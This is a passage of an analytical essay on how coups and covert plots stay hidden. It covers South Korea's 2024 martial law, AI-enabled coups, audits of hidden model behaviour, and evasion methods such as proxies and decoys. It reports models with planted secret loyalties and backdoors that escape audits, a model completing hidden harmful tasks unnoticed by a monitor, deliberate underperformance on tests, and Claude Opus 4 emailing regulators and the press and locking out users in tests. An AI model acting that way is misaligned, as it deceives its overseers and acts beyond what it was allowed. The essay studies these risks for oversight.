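Orbach agrees with much of this but thinks Singh relies too heavily on Ghana and gives too little weight to ideology. In July 1944, German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Nobody could believe this once it was clear that Hitler had survived, because both sides assumed soldiers would not turn against him while he lived. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh's theory recommends. President Erdogan answered through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern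 country can't silence their opponents and will probably need to win allies in the media while still planning. If he is right, modern communications make coups harder to keep secret even without surveillance, because more people have to know in advance.

Direct evidence on how often governments detect such plots is scarce. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh suggests that coups may be rare in countries like Britain partly because effective institutions would catch a plot long before it surfaced, but he says nobody knows if this is why. He also interviewed plotters who explained their coup as a response to recent events, then learned that they had begun planning or considering it years earlier. Some plots evidently survive for years, perhaps because they are little more than talk for most of that time.

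### Martial law in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television and ordered troops to shut down parliament. CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction* reports that a court later found he had conspired with his defence minister, Kim Yong Hyun, to deploy the troops.

Yoon told most of his cabinet very little. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that he called eleven members to his office shortly before the announcement, and that several testified that he told them his decision without inviting discussion. Nine others got the call too late or not at all. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, testified that he had tried to talk Yoon out of it. In November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, nine to three, that prosecutors had not proved that Han intended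 to help Yoon or knew of his plans beforehand. Even the second most senior member of the government may therefore have learned of the plan only that night.

The law required a cabinet meeting, so Yoon had to tell more people than he otherwise might have. He limited the risk by telling them at the last moment. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* describes the court's finding that the meeting was little more than a formality, and that Yoon went ahead as soon as enough ministers had arrived. In Grimes's model, he kept t close to zero for most of the cabinet. The rulings on the cabinet don't establish how many military officers knew in advance, so they don't give a value for N.

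The plan failed despite its secrecy. Within hours, lawmakers got past the soldiers and police around the parliament building and voted to overturn the decree, and the cabinet lifted it. This partly fits Singh's account, because Yoon announced that he was in control and then visibly wasn't. But Singh thinks civilians matter in a coup only if they can influence officers. The vote may have influenced them, but the outcome alone can't prove that it did. Yoon was also a sitting president rather than a rebellious general, so he began with legal authority over the troops and needed to persuade fewer people to get them moving.

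Keeping the group small may also have left some preparations undone. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026) describes two orders that the justice minister, Park Sung-jae, gave to help carry out the decree. He told the head of immigration to have the official responsible for travel bans report to work, and told the head of the prison service to check how much room the prisons had. A larger group of plotters could have made these preparations earlier, but with a greater risk of discovery. Park's orders involved more officials, and the appeals court treated both orders as evidence that he had played a key role in an insurrection.

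The cover-up failed as well. The courts found that Yoon had falsified the official proclamation to hide his failure to consult the cabinet properly, and had later destroyed the document. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for this and related offences. He had also received a life sentence for leading an insurrection. A ruling on his appeal against that sentence is due in January 2027, according to News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026).

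The courts found it easier to establish what officials did than what they had known beforehand. The Supreme Court upheld findings that Han had tried to get ministers to sign a martial law document and had discussed cutting off electricity and water to some media outlets. Many of the people in the room had testified, but almost two years after the declaration the judges still disagreed about whether he had meant to help.

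## AI systems as accomplices and as witnesses

Yoon needed soldiers and officials to carry out martial law, and members of his cabinet later testified in court. If AI systems had done some of this work, fewer people could have refused, leaked or given evidence. But the systems might also have recorded every instruction, and a court could have read those records. An AI system can therefore replace a human accomplice, but it can also be a witness, in the loose sense that it holds evidence its user doesn't control or sends that evidence to someone else.

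### The argument for AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for accomplices. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, and their reluctance limits what a ruler can do. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can resign and employees can talk to the press. Advanced AI could do these people's work, and whoever controls it could make it obey one person or a small group. A plot that once needed thousands of people might then need only a few, or one.

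An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group, made possible by advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They say the AI of 2025 could not enable one. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

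The estimate of how large an AI workforce could be divides the computing power of the largest AI company by that of a human brain. By 2030 that company might be able to run about 10²³ calculations per second, and estimates for a brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the company could run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion people. The range spans a factor of 10,000, and the estimate assumes that AI gets as much out of each calculation as a brain does. It is more useful as evidence that hardware might not limit the size of the workforce than as a forecast.

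AI would also change recruitment. A general who sounds out a colleague risks exposure each time, but a plotter who controls an AI system could test how it responds to an order without anyone else learning of the failures. Copies of a system also tend to behave alike. Suppose a plot needs fifty people, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all fifty comply is about 0.5 per cent. If the plotter instead uses fifty copies of a model that has the same 10 per cent chance of refusing, and they all respond alike, the chance is 90 per cent. Real copies would see different information and wouldn't agree perfectly, but the plotter would still be much closer to needing one agreement than fifty.

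He might not need to automate a whole army either. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because other forces stayed out. In one of their scenarios, a few officers hack the AI system that most of the military uses for advice, and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. This would persuade each officer that the others have already joined, which is what Singh thinks a radio broadcast does.

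### What each kind of plot has to hide

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system is secretly disposed to serve one person or group against its declared purpose. The third is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most powerful systems. The plotter has different things to hide in each case.

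| Risk factor | What everyone can see | What the plotter has to hide | Who might discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | The system, and whose orders it follows | What he intends to order | Legislators or judges who ask what the system would do with an illegal order |
| Secret loyalty | The system and its official purpose | Whom it really serves | Engineers, and auditors of the model or its training data |
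| Exclusive access | That his company or agency has advanced AI | How capable it is and what he does with it | Colleagues, or anyone who can check how he uses the computers |

AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader require the least concealment. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military that trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Everyone knows about the robots, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, has a legitimate reason to want their obedience. He has to hide only an intention to misuse it, and he may not have formed one yet, so cameras and bank records would be of little use. A legislator who noticed the lack of a priority rule before the robots entered service could do more.

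An AI system's secret loyalty hides its sponsor. The head of an AI company is probably best placed to create one, because he controls how the company builds its models. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, he could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one of them ran military equipment, and no other human would have to know. But auditors would have another chance to find the loyalty in each generation. If that chance were 10 per cent each time, and independent of the other audits, they would have about a 41 per cent chance of finding it at least once over five generations. Repeated audits would help much less if they all had the same blind spot.

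A leader with exclusive access to a very capable AI system could hide the act itself by using the system to plan, hack or design weapons without involving a colleague. If the system were also secretly loyal to the leader, it could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated its abilities.

The risk factors reinforce one another. An AI workforce that openly obeys a company head can build AI systems that are secretly loyal to him, and exclusive access makes it harder for anyone else to detect this.

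### How much of the work AI does

AI already helps with much office work. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and statements by large technology companies that AI generated 25 to 30 per cent of their new code. Those figures are probably out of date. Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025.

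None of these figures measures how many people AI has replaced. An employee who drafts a memo with AI still knows what the memo is about, so she can report it. The argument holds only if AI does the whole job and nobody reviews its work.

Suppose that of the fifty people in the interior minister's scheme, twenty keep accounts, rent property and write propaganda, while thirty carry guns. Even if AI replaced all twenty office workers, he would still have to approach thirty people. If each had a one-in-fifty chance of reporting him, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one report would fall from 64 to 45 per cent. AI would be much more help to a company head who planned to hack military systems, because most of that work is done on computers.

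Physical work is harder to automate. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production might cut this to less than $1. But they accept that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Until then, a coup needs people to drive the trucks, guard the prisoners and stand outside parliament. The military AI they describe was designed only to follow instructions, and left its human operators responsible for obeying the law.

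For the same reason, nobody can yet build a private army quickly and quietly. Davidson and colleagues say that an attempt today would take many people a long time, and that others would notice and stop it. Full automation of both design and manufacturing could change this. Even then, they think a company head would more plausibly build a large legitimate industry and convert it to weapons only when the government challenged him. He would again have to hide only his purpose, since his factories would be in plain sight.

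### Planting a secret loyalty

Whether anyone can plant a secret loyalty in an AI model depends on how sophisticated the loyalty has to be. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between models with a general political bias, models with a backdoor that makes them behave badly when they encounter a particular trigger, and models that scheme for their sponsor in many different situations. Backdoors are already feasible. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create one in models of several sizes. They judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a sponsor in this way, but may acquire them soon.

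In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an openly available model to favour a particular politician. In narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action that would benefit him. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations designed to trigger it, at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without those circumstances, and at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

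This shows that a developer can tie a model's behaviour to one person's interests. But the models had only one way of helping him, whereas Davidson and colleagues use "secret loyalty" for a system that flexibly pursues its sponsor's interests, as a good spy would. They wrote in 2025 that planting such loyalties took so much technical work that it would be very difficult to do unnoticed in a prominent model. The engineers who do this work are potential witnesses until AI can do it instead.

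A loyal model also has to avoid getting caught when it acts. Anthropic tested this for its system card on Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model in May 2025. Testers gave the model an ordinary task and a harmful one, and told it to complete both without making a second AI model suspicious. Opus 4 never succeeded when the second model could read its reasoning, but it succeeded 19 per cent of the time when its reasoning was private. Newer models may well be better at this, but the gap suggests that being able to read a model's reasoning helps a monitor a lot.

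### Finding a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger also tested how well auditors could find the loyalty by prompting the finished models. None of the five techniques they tried revealed it unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. Knowing the circumstances that activated the loyalty didn't help. When the auditor knew the politician, the most successful technique revealed the loyalty in 17 per cent of responses, and many tests still found nothing. An AI agent that ran its own audits also couldn't reliably tell the altered models from normal ones without the politician's name.

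The 17 per cent is the share of responses that were revealing, five out of thirty. An auditor needs only one such response if she recognises it, so an audit could succeed more often than 17 per cent of the time. She could also guess at the beneficiary. Few people are in a position to corrupt a major AI model, so the heads of the company and the government would be obvious suspects.

Recognising a revealing response is also difficult, though. When the auditing agent received full details of the loyalty, the altered models displayed it in 40 to 50 per cent of audits. But unaltered models sometimes seemed loyal too, the smallest in 70 per cent of audits. Leading questions about a politician may elicit the answers an auditor expects.

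Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for anything concerning, and it picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the total, though less precisely than at higher proportions. This method requires access to the data, which the developer controls, and Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors may not get that access.

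In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a wider range of hidden behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model repeatedly and could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. On the hardest group of models, its average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent.

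Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped with some of the easier models, but the best tools generated many varied prompts. The agent also failed to make good use of some of the help it received. In one case it received a description of the hidden behaviour but mistook it for flattery.

Ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted in this way may be easier to find than ones that arise less directly. But their investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a similar exercise from 2025, in which three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. In another exercise that year, prompting alone wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

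An outsider who can only question a finished model is in a weak position. Being able to inspect the training data would help. A company head with something to hide would presumably restrict access, citing commercial secrecy or national security, but many honest company heads would do the same.

### Records and refusals

An AI accomplice can create evidence that a human one would not. An order that a minister gives an aide in person may leave no record, but to instruct an AI system he has to type or speak to a computer, which can store his exact words. If he asks how his militia could frighten voters before an election, the log is direct evidence of his purpose, and a prosecutor doesn't need an accomplice to confess.

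A log of conversations with an AI system is useful only if it survives. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs as part of protecting AI systems from insiders. Their main concern is unauthorised changes to the model, but the same protection would stop a minister from erasing his conversations.

An AI system can also refuse to help. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long account of how it wants its Claude models to behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the models' behaviour. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes its instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The constitution compares this to a soldier's refusal to fire on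 peaceful protesters.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't want the benefits or control of AI to be concentrated in the hands of a few. It presents this as a core reason for having the Model Spec, its formal framework for how models behave.

A rule like Anthropic's can stop only requests that the model recognises as part of a power grab. When South Korea's justice minister asked how much room the prisons had, the question was routine on its own, and an AI system would have had little reason to refuse it. Davidson and colleagues also expect plotters to use legal arguments. A military AI system that follows the letter of the law might accept a loophole that human officers would dismiss, and a leader could use powerful AI advisers to search for one.

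An AI system's refusal also doesn't warn anyone unless somebody else reads the log. A general who refuses to join a coup can tell the president about the plot. If an AI system refuses, the only person who knows may be the one who asked, and he can try a different system.

### Reports to outsiders

In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 did more than refuse. In one, testers gave it access to a simulated pharmaceutical company's files and email. It found that executives planned to conceal 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. Before the simulated user could intervene, it emailed the evidence to the US drug regulator and a government inspector, with copies to a financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica. In other tests it locked users out of computer systems.

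The testers had encouraged this by instructing the model to act boldly and follow its conscience. Subtler instructions led to similar but somewhat less extreme actions. Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 by Opus 4 and between 36 and 45 by each of three other Claude models. These counts include all kinds of actions, not only reports of wrongdoing. A minister planning a coup wouldn't tell his AI system to follow its conscience, so the tests are weak evidence about whether it would report him.

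VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press* reported that the behaviour was unpopular. Anthropic had said that contacting authorities or the press might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

The pharmaceutical test illustrates the danger. The company and its files were simulated, so there was no fraud, but the model reported the files' contents as fact to real agencies' addresses. The minister could exploit this by planting forged invoices in an opposition party's files, which might lead the party's own AI system to accuse its treasurer of a crime.

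AI systems could also make many honest mistakes, because the base-rate problem applies here. If 100 of ten million business tasks involve a serious crime, and AI systems report 90 per cent of those and one in 10,000 of the rest, they will send 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. An agency that receives mostly false reports may soon stop reading them.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to prevent this. An AI system would have to use an authorised channel, and someone would check that its claim was coherent and didn't contradict reliable evidence. Reports would normally go first to the organisation's own compliance office. They could go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter was urgent or the office failed to act. Investigations would use a pseudonym for the source, and only designated investigators could look up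 its identity.

These rules would probably reduce false accusations, but they are poorly suited to reporting a coup. Because the minister may control the compliance office, a lot would depend on who decides what counts as urgent. Slavkovik and colleagues also reserve protected whistleblowing for reports about the company that produced the system. They treat a report about a user as an exception to confidentiality, and this would include a report about a minister using a commercial AI system.

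A European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but Slavkovik and colleagues question whether it covers an engineer who builds a machine to make the report. They also see little reason for companies to build such a machine, since it would cost money, expose their own conduct and give hackers another way into their systems.

### Training, logs and the power to change them

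Slavkovik and colleagues describe an AI agent as having at least two masters. Its producer can monitor and modify both its behaviour and its internal workings, while its user can observe and adjust only its behaviour. An AI system is therefore a more credible witness against its user than against its producer.

Anthropic could weaken its rule that Claude should refuse even Anthropic, because it writes the constitution and trains the models on it. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that the language of constitutions and virtue risks obscuring who has the power to shape an AI system. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early to make the document difficult to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and the public debate has barely begun. Both points seem right, but if a company can easily correct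 its rules, a future head of the company can easily weaken them.

A company head might not have to change the public model's rules to get an AI accomplice. Davidson and colleagues note that AI company employees have access to versions of models with few safety restrictions. The head could demand private, unmonitored use of one, on the grounds that it makes him more productive. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter statement of the argument, concedes that a leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but says he couldn't remove others, such as government oversight, on his own.

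Whether AI adds a witness to the minister's scheme or removes one therefore depends on which system he uses.

| System the minister uses | Who trains it | Who holds the logs | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company's commercial service | The company | The company | Adds a witness that he can't order to stay silent |
| A contractor's model on the ministry's computers | The contractor | The ministry | May refuse him, but he can probably suppress the record |
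| A model that his own staff retrain and run | His staff | His staff | Removes office workers as witnesses and adds the technical staff |

The foreign company might never look at his conversations, or might want his government's business enough to ignore them. But he can't be sure of either, and he can't delete what it has stored. He would have more control over the contractor's model, although the contractor might have kept a copy of the logs or built in a rule he doesn't know about.

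If the minister has his own model, he controls both its training and its logs, but he needs skilled people to alter them. An engineer told to remove a rule against helping with coups can probably guess why. The minister now depends on perhaps three engineers instead of twenty clerks and planners, but each engineer knows more than any clerk did. He could do without the engineers only if AI systems did their work too, and the head of a leading AI company is likely to have that option long before he does.

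## Ways of staying hidden and what each costs

Someone who wants to hide an action can interfere with monitoring at any stage. He can leave fewer traces to collect, or falsify the records that watchers store. He can act through other people, so that identifying them doesn't identify him. He can make interpretation harder by hiding inside ordinary activity or by adding noise, and he can finish before anyone acts on the analysis. All of these methods have drawbacks, and most create new traces.

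### Leaving fewer traces

Future software can't recover a trace that nobody collected, so the minister with the secret militia might give his orders in person and leave his phone at home.

This would slow him down. An instruction he could have sent in seconds would take an evening's drive, and the militia's commander couldn't reach him if something went wrong. Avoiding monitored services altogether would mean giving up far more. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, the privacy scholars Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum write that an ordinary citizen who does this has little access to credit or insurance and lives far from centres of business. A minister could not live this way and stay in office. Brunton and Nissenbaum think the sacrifices are growing.

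Avoiding one kind of record leaves the others in place. Brunton and Nissenbaum imagine a city-dweller whose phone loses its signal underground. Her travel pass still records that she entered the subway, her badge records her arrival at work, and a smart electricity meter can show when she is up and about at home.

A gap in what monitors see can itself be informative. Lopes (2024), in *The Evolution of Secrecy*, a Canadian officer's staff-college paper, points out that an adversary could tell when a military base was on high alert by tracking the volume of its encrypted traffic, without reading any messages. A phone left at home is a similar signal if its owner normally carries it everywhere.

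How much a gap reveals depends on whether the investigator already has suspects. Suppose each of 5,000 office-holders leaves their phone off or at home on one evening in twenty. One minister's silent phone is very weak evidence, since it happens about 18 times a year. If an investigator already suspects that minister and three particular generals, and all four phones go silent on the same evening, the evidence is much stronger, since that would happen by chance only about once in 440 years. But about 250 of the 5,000 phones are silent on any evening, and those 250 contain about 159 million different groups of four. Software that searched for silent groups without starting from a suspect would find far too many to investigate.

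The calculation assumes that people switch off their phones independently, but officials often do so together for a secure meeting. Published tests of absence as a signal are hard to find, so its value is uncertain. Leaving fewer traces also does nothing about human witnesses, such as the driver who took the minister to the estate.

### Hiding inside ordinary activity

The minister could make sure the records look innocent instead of avoiding them. Watchers can't investigate every delivery van or official visit, so they may not look closely at an act that resembles thousands of others.

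A disguise may hide only a small part of an operation, as an alleged plot in September 2026 shows. World Israel News' *Pro-Iranian terrorists indicted for international plots against Jews, US military bases* (2026) describes a US indictment over a plan to bomb RAF Fairford, an English air base that American aircraft use. Prosecutors say the plotters put commercial decals on three vans to make them look like they belonged to fuel-delivery and swimming-pool companies. The vans might have looked ordinary to a passer-by or on camera. But the decals did not hide the surveillance of the base that the plotters had allegedly arranged, or their alleged payments for vans, fuel and explosive materials. The plot failed, though no court has yet tested the allegations.

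The minister has better cover because his job already involves armed men and closed meetings. He could register the militia as village guards and describe its training as a routine exercise. He would then have to act as if this were true, visiting only as often as a minister normally would and supplying rifles but not armoured vehicles, which would limit the size and speed of the scheme.

Disguising an operation as ordinary activity also requires paperwork that someone can check. A real exercise produces a plan, a fuel bill and a report, and the official who normally runs the village guards will know if these are missing. The disguise works better against strangers and automated systems than against colleagues who know what is ordinary.

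### Noise and decoys

Brunton and Nissenbaum define obfuscation as deliberately producing noise modelled on an existing signal, to make a collection of data more ambiguous and harder to use. They illustrate it with a spider that fills its web with rough copies of itself, which give it a second or two to escape when a wasp attacks. They also mention lawyers who hand over huge numbers of loosely relevant documents in the hope of hiding an important one.

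Obfuscation can work without fooling anyone for long. *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, an earlier paper by the same two scholars, describes the purpose of obfuscation as confusing an adversary or simply adding to the time and cost of separating good data from bad.

Suppose the minister hides one trip to the training estate among nine decoy trips. An investigator who needs a day to check each trip may take ten days, which could be enough of a delay if the militia is about to move. Software that needs a minute per trip would finish in ten minutes. AI therefore weakens any noise that only uses up analysts' time.

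Better decoys would take longer to dismiss, but they are harder to produce. For a false trip to match phone, plate-reader and fuel records, someone more or less has to make the trip. The minister would have to send nine drivers to an empty field, and they would wonder why.

Hiding in noise takes less effort when many people make it. Howe, in *Surveillance Countermeasures*, argues that a web service may be able to filter out one user's false requests, but will find this far harder when tens of thousands of users send them. The Tor browser also relies on numbers, mixing each person's traffic with that of its other users. These methods suit people whose activity resembles everyone else's, and Brunton and Nissenbaum present obfuscation as a way for ordinary citizens to resist institutions that know too much about them. They suit an interior minister less well, because a country has only one and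 its investigators can follow that person in particular.

Noise also fails against a watcher who has a lead from another source. For example, if a guard at the estate remembers the date of the minister's visit, all nine decoys are useless.

### False records

AI has made some false documents very easy to make. Bell (2025), in *Data Security Concerns Rise as Surveillance Becomes Ubiquitous*, reports that in April 2025 a Polish researcher used ChatGPT to generate a nearly perfect fake passport, which passed an identity check of the kind financial institutions use. ChatGPT's policies changed afterwards to prevent such requests. In another case, a North Korean intelligence officer got into an American cybersecurity firm using stolen credentials and an AI-enhanced photograph.

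These cases show that a fake can pass one check, but a lasting false identity has to be consistent with every record it creates. Easy forgery therefore helps most with identities that someone needs only once.

A false record can also become evidence against whoever made it, as Yoon's falsified proclamation did. It doesn't work on a watcher who has an independent copy of the original. An official who controls the registry has much less to fear from domestic checks.

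### Proxies

A camera can film an arsonist's face clearly without helping anyone find his sponsor. Russia has relied on this to hide its role since 2022, when it invaded Ukraine and European governments expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers. The risk firm Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of recorded incidents in Europe before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024 (Cole 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*).

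The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, and the think tank Globsec keep a detailed count of incidents linked to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 between February 2022 and February 2026, involving 172 people. About 95 per cent of these people had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Almost all did it for money, 44 had criminal records, and 11 were under 18. Amateurs may be easier to catch than trained officers, so these figures could overstate their share. Even so, the expulsions make a real shift towards amateurs likely.

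Many recruits know very little. In March 2024, three young men set fire to a London warehouse that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. British investigators say the men did not know they were working for Russia (Sahuquillo, 2026, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*). Dylan Earl, who directed them, was in touch with the Russian paramilitary group Wagner through Telegram.

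Splitting up an operation helps hide it from several watchers. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the 'New Threat' Environment*, a commentary from a British defence institute, explains that planners can break an operation into small parts and give each to someone with little or no connection to an intelligence service. These recruits also start outside the surveillance that security services have built around known spies, according to a Dutch police chief quoted by Hvylya. A German security source told reporters for OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* that low-level agents are "cheap, fast and safe".

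Saboteurs hired remotely are cheap but not very reliable. In one case described in Fakti.bg's *How a Cuban dance teacher organized sabotage for Russia*, a recruiter who called himself Dios hired a former Colombian soldier and arranged his travel to Romania without ever meeting him. Police caught the man near his target before he had set fire to anything, and a court sentenced him to six years in prison. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, though they can't count plots they never noticed.

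Killings appear to cost much more than arson. Many of the people who travelled to another country for Russian sabotage received only a few hundred euros. US prosecutors alleged in 2024 that Iran's intelligence ministry had arranged for a drug smuggler to offer two Canadians $350,000, plus expenses, to murder an Iranian dissident and his companion. According to RUSI, the smuggler and the Canadians mostly communicated on an encrypted platform, but prosecutors evidently still learned the price. In July 2026 a British court convicted a 19-year-old Norwegian who had been promised €25,000 for a killing. Népszava's *Irán bűnbandákon keresztül szervez támadásokat Európában, fiatalokat is toboroznak* (2026) reports that he received his instructions online and that police arrested him before the attack. British and American authorities link the Swedish gang behind the job to the Iranian state.

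A sponsor who has never met his agents has no reason to trust them, so he asks for proof. The London arsonists filmed their fire. Tress reports in *US charges 3 Iran-backed operatives with terror attacks against Jews* that the men charged over RAF Fairford allegedly directed other attackers during live video calls. The indictment covers nearly 20 attacks and attempted attacks in Europe and the United States. Recruitment also leaves a record of advertisements, messages and payments. A team of journalists eventually identified Dios by comparing court documents with official statements, social media posts and leaked data.

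Successful agents also tend to get more work. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) studied 145 agents and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. An analysis in The Moscow Times (2026) therefore objects to calling them disposable, and points out that Soviet services also handled agents remotely, by radio. Reusing an agent avoids the risk of recruiting another, but it connects operations that would otherwise look unrelated.

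In January 2025, someone set fire to a village shop in Estonia, and later that month to a Tallinn restaurant called Slava Ukraina. Investigators found that one Moldovan man had organised both fires for Russian military intelligence, the first as a test. A court sentenced him to six and a half years. His cousin, who had helped with the restaurant fire without knowing about the Russian sponsor, received two and a half, according to Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus*.

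Proxies protect the sponsor much better than they protect themselves. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but ICCT attributes only 15 incidents there to Russia over four years, because the authorities rarely identify the perpetrators. Some of the 320 may also have had nothing to do with Russia. Attribution is slow as well. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its update, 29 had happened before the new monitoring period began.

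Arrests can disrupt Russian sabotage networks in Europe but are unlikely to deter the services that direct them, according to a November 2026 study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals, threats remain*. Incidents rose by 16 per cent in the year to September 2026, as The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) also reports, and the use of arson and explosives roughly doubled. The study still concluded that the campaign had failed strategically, since military aid to Ukraine continued.

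Russia may be dissatisfied with amateurs. In May 2026, Poland's internal security service said Russia was moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Schuurman found that Russian networks use handlers and intermediaries to keep officers at a distance, but that lapses in the officers' own security sometimes expose a direct link.

### Finishing before anyone responds

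Attackers who leave the country are harder to pursue because investigators often need another country's permission to continue. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance quoted in RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), says that money moves quickly while legal and cross-border cooperation moves slowly. About half of the people in ICCT's data travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards. In November 2025, saboteurs entered Poland, blew up a railway track and immediately returned to Belarus.

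Leaving quickly works only if the destination country won't cooperate with investigators. The Moldovan cousins also fled after the restaurant fire, but police caught them in Italy, and an Estonian court had sentenced them by July.

Acting quickly leaves less time to prepare, since a team that arrives on the day of an attack can't rehearse. Entering and leaving the country around the time of the attack also gives investigators a short list of travellers to examine. Speed helps least against people who can respond on the spot, such as guards or the lawmakers who overturned Yoon's martial law decree.

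### What office and money improve

High office makes some of these methods easier and others harder. Ministers have public diaries, bodyguards and secretaries, so it is harder for them to disappear for an evening than for an unemployed man in a rented room, who can do so every week.

Holding office helps most with false records and ordinary-looking cover, because an official can issue genuine documents and give unusual orders that sound routine. States can also offer recruits things that money can't buy. ICCT describes several people Russia had convicted or wanted for crimes who suddenly disappeared from its wanted lists and reappeared in Europe as saboteurs. A state can also shelter recruiters on its own territory, where foreign police can't reach them.

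Wealth helps more with creating noise and using proxies. A company head can pay lawyers to bury a regulator in documents, or hire intermediaries who never learn his name. But arson and vandalism are now cheap enough that people without office or great wealth can commission them. For a famous person, a proxy is useful partly because someone obscure attracts less attention.

### Whether AI favours the hider or the seeker

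The best evidence that AI helps people stay hidden is the fake passport and the enhanced photograph, which made it easier to pass a single identity check. AI could also plan an operation, check a cover story against public records and correct mistakes beforehand, but there is less evidence that this already matters. The accounts of sabotage in Europe describe human recruiters using messaging apps, and the mistakes that exposed them were often basic.

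Lopes also expects AI to relieve the seekers' shortage of analysts, and the experiments on anonymous forum accounts support this. The investigation that identified Dios took months of comparing documents and posts, and AI now looks suited to much of that work.

Neither set of evidence reveals much about careful hiders. AI probably favours the seeker in long or repeated operations, and the hider in a brief act that has to pass only one check. It makes less difference when an arrested recruit knows nothing useful, or when the sponsor lives in a country that won't extradite him.

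The table compares the methods from the position of a powerful actor.

| Method | Main cost | New trace | Watcher it fails against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving fewer traces | Slow communication; little help in an emergency | A gap in a normal routine, especially one that several suspects share | Human witnesses, and investigators who already have suspects |
| Hiding inside ordinary activity | Limits on size, timing and behaviour | Paperwork for the cover activity | Colleagues who know what is normal |
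| Noise and decoys | Money and staff for convincing decoys | The decoys themselves, and the people who produced them | Anyone with an independent lead, and software that checks quickly |
| False records | Upkeep that grows with each use | Mismatches with other records | Holders of independent copies, such as foreign banks |
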